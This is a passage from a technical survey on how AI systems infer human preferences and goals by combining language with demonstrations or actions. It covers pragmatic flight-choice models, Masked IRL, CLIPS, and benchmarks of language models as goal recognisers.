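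Their model assumes that a speaker has two reasons for choosing an utterance $u$. She wants to get the right flight now, and she wants to describe her preferences $\theta$ for later:

$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the present choice matters to her. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the utterance into a probability for each set of preferences.

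Suppose a customer says "the JetBlue flight" when the options are a direct JetBlue flight and an American flight with a stop. She may like JetBlue or direct flights. Either preference leads her to the same flight, which "the JetBlue flight" and "the direct flight" identify equally well, so $P_{\text{action}}$ is 0.5 in both cases. But someone describing her preferences might mention JetBlue 90% of the time if she likes the airline, and 10% of the time if she only wants to avoid stops. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of her words is 0.7 if she likes JetBlue and 0.3 if she likes direct flights. The odds are therefore 7 to 3 that she likes JetBlue, whereas her choice of flight alone would leave them even.

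Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games between pairs of online workers, and set aside 91 of the games to test their models. One player received random preferences over eight flight features and, in the first round, described the best of three flights to the second player. Each later round had three new flights, and the second player could choose one immediately or ask for another description. A wrong choice also led to a new description. The models read the utterances from the test games and then picked the best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three, where a random guess would be right a third of the time.

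| How the model interprets the words | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only as a choice of flight | 52.8% |
| Only as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| As both | 59.1% |
| As whichever works better in each round, chosen with hindsight | 62.9% |

Combining language and trajectories gives a small gain. A model with perfect information about three of the eight preferences and none about the others would score 60.2%.

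The descriptions helped most in the early rounds, because people begin with what they care about most. They then tend to mention the same features again, while each new choice of flight reveals something about all eight features. The choices therefore became more important in later rounds.

However, the assistant never saw which flight the customer chose. The part of the model that guessed it from her words was right 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds where it guessed wrong, the combined model's lead over the description-only model after six utterances grew from about 2 percentage points to 6. This suggests that seeing actual choices would help more than the table implies. But the test used the 91 games in which the human players had communicated best, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder.

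### Masked IRL: marking what matters

A robot's state contains many numbers that are irrelevant to the task, and a reward network trained on a few demonstrations may rely on them. For example, if a laptop stood on the left in every demonstration, "avoid the laptop" and "keep to the right" would fit the data equally well. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to rule out rewards that depend on such coincidences.

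In the task, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state is a list of 19 numbers that give the positions of these objects and the position and rotation of the gripper. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

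The reward network takes the state and the instruction $\ell$, and trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\big|\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}$ is the usual maximum-entropy loss on the demonstrations, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$th entry. If moving the person changes the predicted reward from 0.4 to 0.6 when the instruction is about the laptop, the loss rises by $0.2\lambda$. The same change in reward adds nothing to the loss if it comes from moving the laptop. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes reward changes caused by parts of the state that the language model marked as irrelevant.

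A simpler method is to set the numbers marked irrelevant to zero, but a wrong mark then destroys information the task needs, whereas the extra loss only discourages the network from using it. Hwang and colleagues tested both methods. With perfect marks, both beat a network that received the instruction but no marks. With GPT-4o's marks, the extra loss still helped, but zeroing did poorly, especially with more demonstrations.

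In the test, each method predicted which of two new trajectories a simulated person would prefer. There were 242 possible preferences, each a combination of things to approach, avoid or ignore. The network without marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to do equally well.

### When the instruction is vague too

"Stay away" doesn't identify what to avoid. Hwang and colleagues clarify such instructions by giving GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table but the shortest path doesn't, the language model can infer "Stay away from the table". If several interpretations fit, it lists them all.

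They tried this with six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others gave only the object ("Table"). The clarified instructions included the correct one 76.4% of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time for a missing object and half the time for a missing verb.

Clarifying the instructions also raised the share of marked numbers that were actually relevant from 53% to 71%. The share was 79% for instructions that had been clear from the start. GPT-4o found slightly fewer of the relevant numbers after clarification, 88% instead of 91%, perhaps because a wrong clarification draws attention to the wrong object.

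On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than the network without marks did with vague instructions. This comparison changes both the network and the instructions. Hwang and colleagues also trained the networks on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the typical gain may be smaller.

They also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, with two experts guiding it by hand. When they used each learned reward to pick the best of the recorded test trajectories, GPT-4o's marks reduced the loss of true reward by 44.8%. But they didn't train a policy on the learned reward, and small errors in a reward do the most harm during that training.

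These experiments show that using language carefully helps, but because every method received both demonstrations and instructions, they don't show how much better the two inputs are than one. Simply adding an instruction may help little. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot policy given the instruction succeeded in 47.8% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, while a version trained without any instruction succeeded in 44.6%. The second version did nearly as well because the scenes were so similar to those in training that the camera view was usually enough to identify the task.

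### Inferring a goal from actions and a request

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison between using language and trajectories together and using either alone. Its method, CLIPS, extends the earlier work on inferring goals from the actions of agents with limited planning. A person and a robot share a maze with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The person wants one gem and asks the robot for help, for example with "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

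CLIPS assumes that the person makes a plan $\pi$ for both of them to reach a goal $g$, carries out their own part, and mentions some of the robot's part aloud. It updates the probability of each goal and plan with

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \;\propto\; P(g, \pi)\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action and $u_t$ is what they say, if anything. To calculate the last term, the program turns the next steps of a plan into possible commands, such as "hand over key 2, which is red". A language model then estimates how likely someone with that command in mind would be to use the observed words.

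The robot must not treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. Otherwise, a robot that had been standing still would infer that the goal required no help.

The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over the remaining goals. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so the robot opens that one without knowing which gem the person wants.

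Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built 30 problems in the maze and 25 in a simulated home. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal:

| Evidence used | Maze | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Actions and words, judged by people | 0.67 | – |
| Actions and words, judged by GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |

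Actions alone revealed very little in the maze, where guessing among the four gems would give a probability of 0.25. They were much more useful when added to words, raising the probability from 0.55 to 0.74. A problem set in the home shows why. The person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The words identify the items, and the plates show how many of each to bring.

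In the maze, a robot that took the request literally also needed plans about 55% longer than those of CLIPS. For example, when reaching the gem required two red keys, it fetched only the one that the person had asked for.

These figures depend on the problems, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed to vary how much the actions and the words revealed. They allowed only one request per maze problem because more would have made the goal obvious. CLIPS also assumes that the person plans roughly rationally. It checks every possible goal and plan, which becomes impractical when there are many.

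### Pretrained models as goal guessers

GPT-4V, a model from 2023, did barely better than chance in the maze, but newer models do better on some tests of this kind. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models part of a list of actions, such as stacking blocks or driving trucks, and an average of about 14 possible goals. The models had to give each goal a probability without seeing any examples.

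Gusmão and colleagues compared them with a conventional program that works out which actions are unavoidable for each goal and counts how many of them have occurred. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place:

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions | Goals in first place with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 44.8% | 1.3 | 98.8% |
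| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 0.1 | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS led when shown few actions partly because it named almost five goals at once. When shown all the actions, it usually named one goal and was nearly always right. GPT-4o did no better after seeing ten times as many actions, which suggests that it relied on what people usually do in such situations and largely ignored what this agent did. Qwen often returned no answer.

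GPT-OSS, a small model, surprisingly beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the test. GPT-OSS wrote several times as much text per problem, so it may have done more reasoning before it answered. The prompt asked for the probabilities before the explanation, which may have hurt the performance of models that reason mainly in their visible answer.

All the agents in this test followed a working plan. Gusmão and colleagues removed some actions from the lists but never included a wrong one, and they name incorrect actions as a topic for future work.

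Recordings of real people are less tidy. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test with 3,477 recordings from devices worn by 348 people. The best vision-language model picked the right goal from several options 84% of the time, compared with 93% for humans. But the people weren't doing these ordinary activities badly, so the test doesn't measure how well models infer goals from suboptimal behaviour. In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) asked four models to describe intentions in 30 still images. The models often failed on scenes of bullying or cheating, where what someone appears to be doing may differ from what they want. Smaller models sometimes named the right intention but gave the wrong visual reason for it.

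None of these tests measures whether a pretrained model can name the goal behind failed, clumsy or misdirected behaviour, and no other test from 2025 or 2026 seems to. *Act with Intent* (2026), which trains a robot policy on intentions described by a vision-language model, lists learning from unsuccessful behaviour as a next step. Its method cannot detect when an intention is wrong. So it is unknown whether a current model could infer the goal when a gripper circles the wrong side of the table, as SRI learned to do from known rewards.

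### What a learned prior adds

A pretrained model's main advantage is that it has already learned which goals are common. Someone who reaches for a cutlery drawer probably wants cutlery, and a model can predict this without any recordings of that person. This knowledge serves as a prior, whereas SRI has to learn its prior from tasks with known rewards.

The same prior makes unusual goals harder to recognise. Suppose cell 8 has a coffee machine, so a model starts with odds of 19 to 1 that cell 8 is the goal. The demonstrator wants cell 2 and steps towards it with probability 0.6. A recording that breaks off in cell 3 divides the odds by 2.25, so it takes four independent recordings like this before cell 2 becomes the more likely goal ($2.25^4 \approx 25.6$). With equal priors, one recording would be enough. A model that ignores the evidence, as GPT-4o largely did in the planning test, would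 still favour cell 8 after any number of recordings.

A pretrained model also contains assumptions about how people pursue their goals. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared several language models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions. The models, including GPT-4o, predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. These predictions resembled people's expectations of each other.

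This is close to the shared assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must use to work out what others want. It would help a model reject the idea that a beginner at chess is trying to lose. But it could lead the model to conclude that Alice, who keeps putting off her paper, doesn't care about it.

### When to ask for a sentence and when for a trajectory

Experiments on human teaching help to show when each input works better. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had online players collect coloured shapes worth different numbers of points. A teacher who knew the values helped the learner after each round, either by sending messages or by playing the round while the learner watched. Some teachers saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, while others saw only the values. The learners' average scores were:

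| Teaching | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners without a teacher also scored 59, so messages did not help on average when the teacher couldn't refer to what the learner saw. Demonstrations still worked as well as before.

A later study by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), also called *Show or tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. When teacher and learner saw the same features, messages conveyed complicated rules better than demonstrations did. A teacher could write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", but learners who watched a demonstration tended to infer a simpler rule. For example, someone who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that only triangles mattered. Most of these demonstrators played perfectly, so mistakes in the demonstrations don't explain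 the difference.

These results suggest that someone who has to recover a task and can ask for more information should first list the goals that still fit and compare them. It's better to ask for a sentence if the demonstrator can name the difference in words that the learner can connect to what it observes. The question "Is it the laptop you're avoiding?" takes seconds to answer, while many recordings might not show whether it's the laptop or the table. A sentence is also better when nobody knows how the demonstrator errs. For example, if half of all demonstrators walk to the wrong end, a sincere answer will reveal the goal even though more walks won't.

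Another trajectory is worth asking for if the difference is hard to put into words, such as how far from the laptop is far enough, or if the person and the learner don't perceive the same features. A trajectory also becomes more useful once the person has mentioned their main preferences and started to repeat them, as happened in the flight game. The new trajectory should start where the remaining possible goals require different moves, such as at cell 9 if the goal could still be cell 8 or cell 10.
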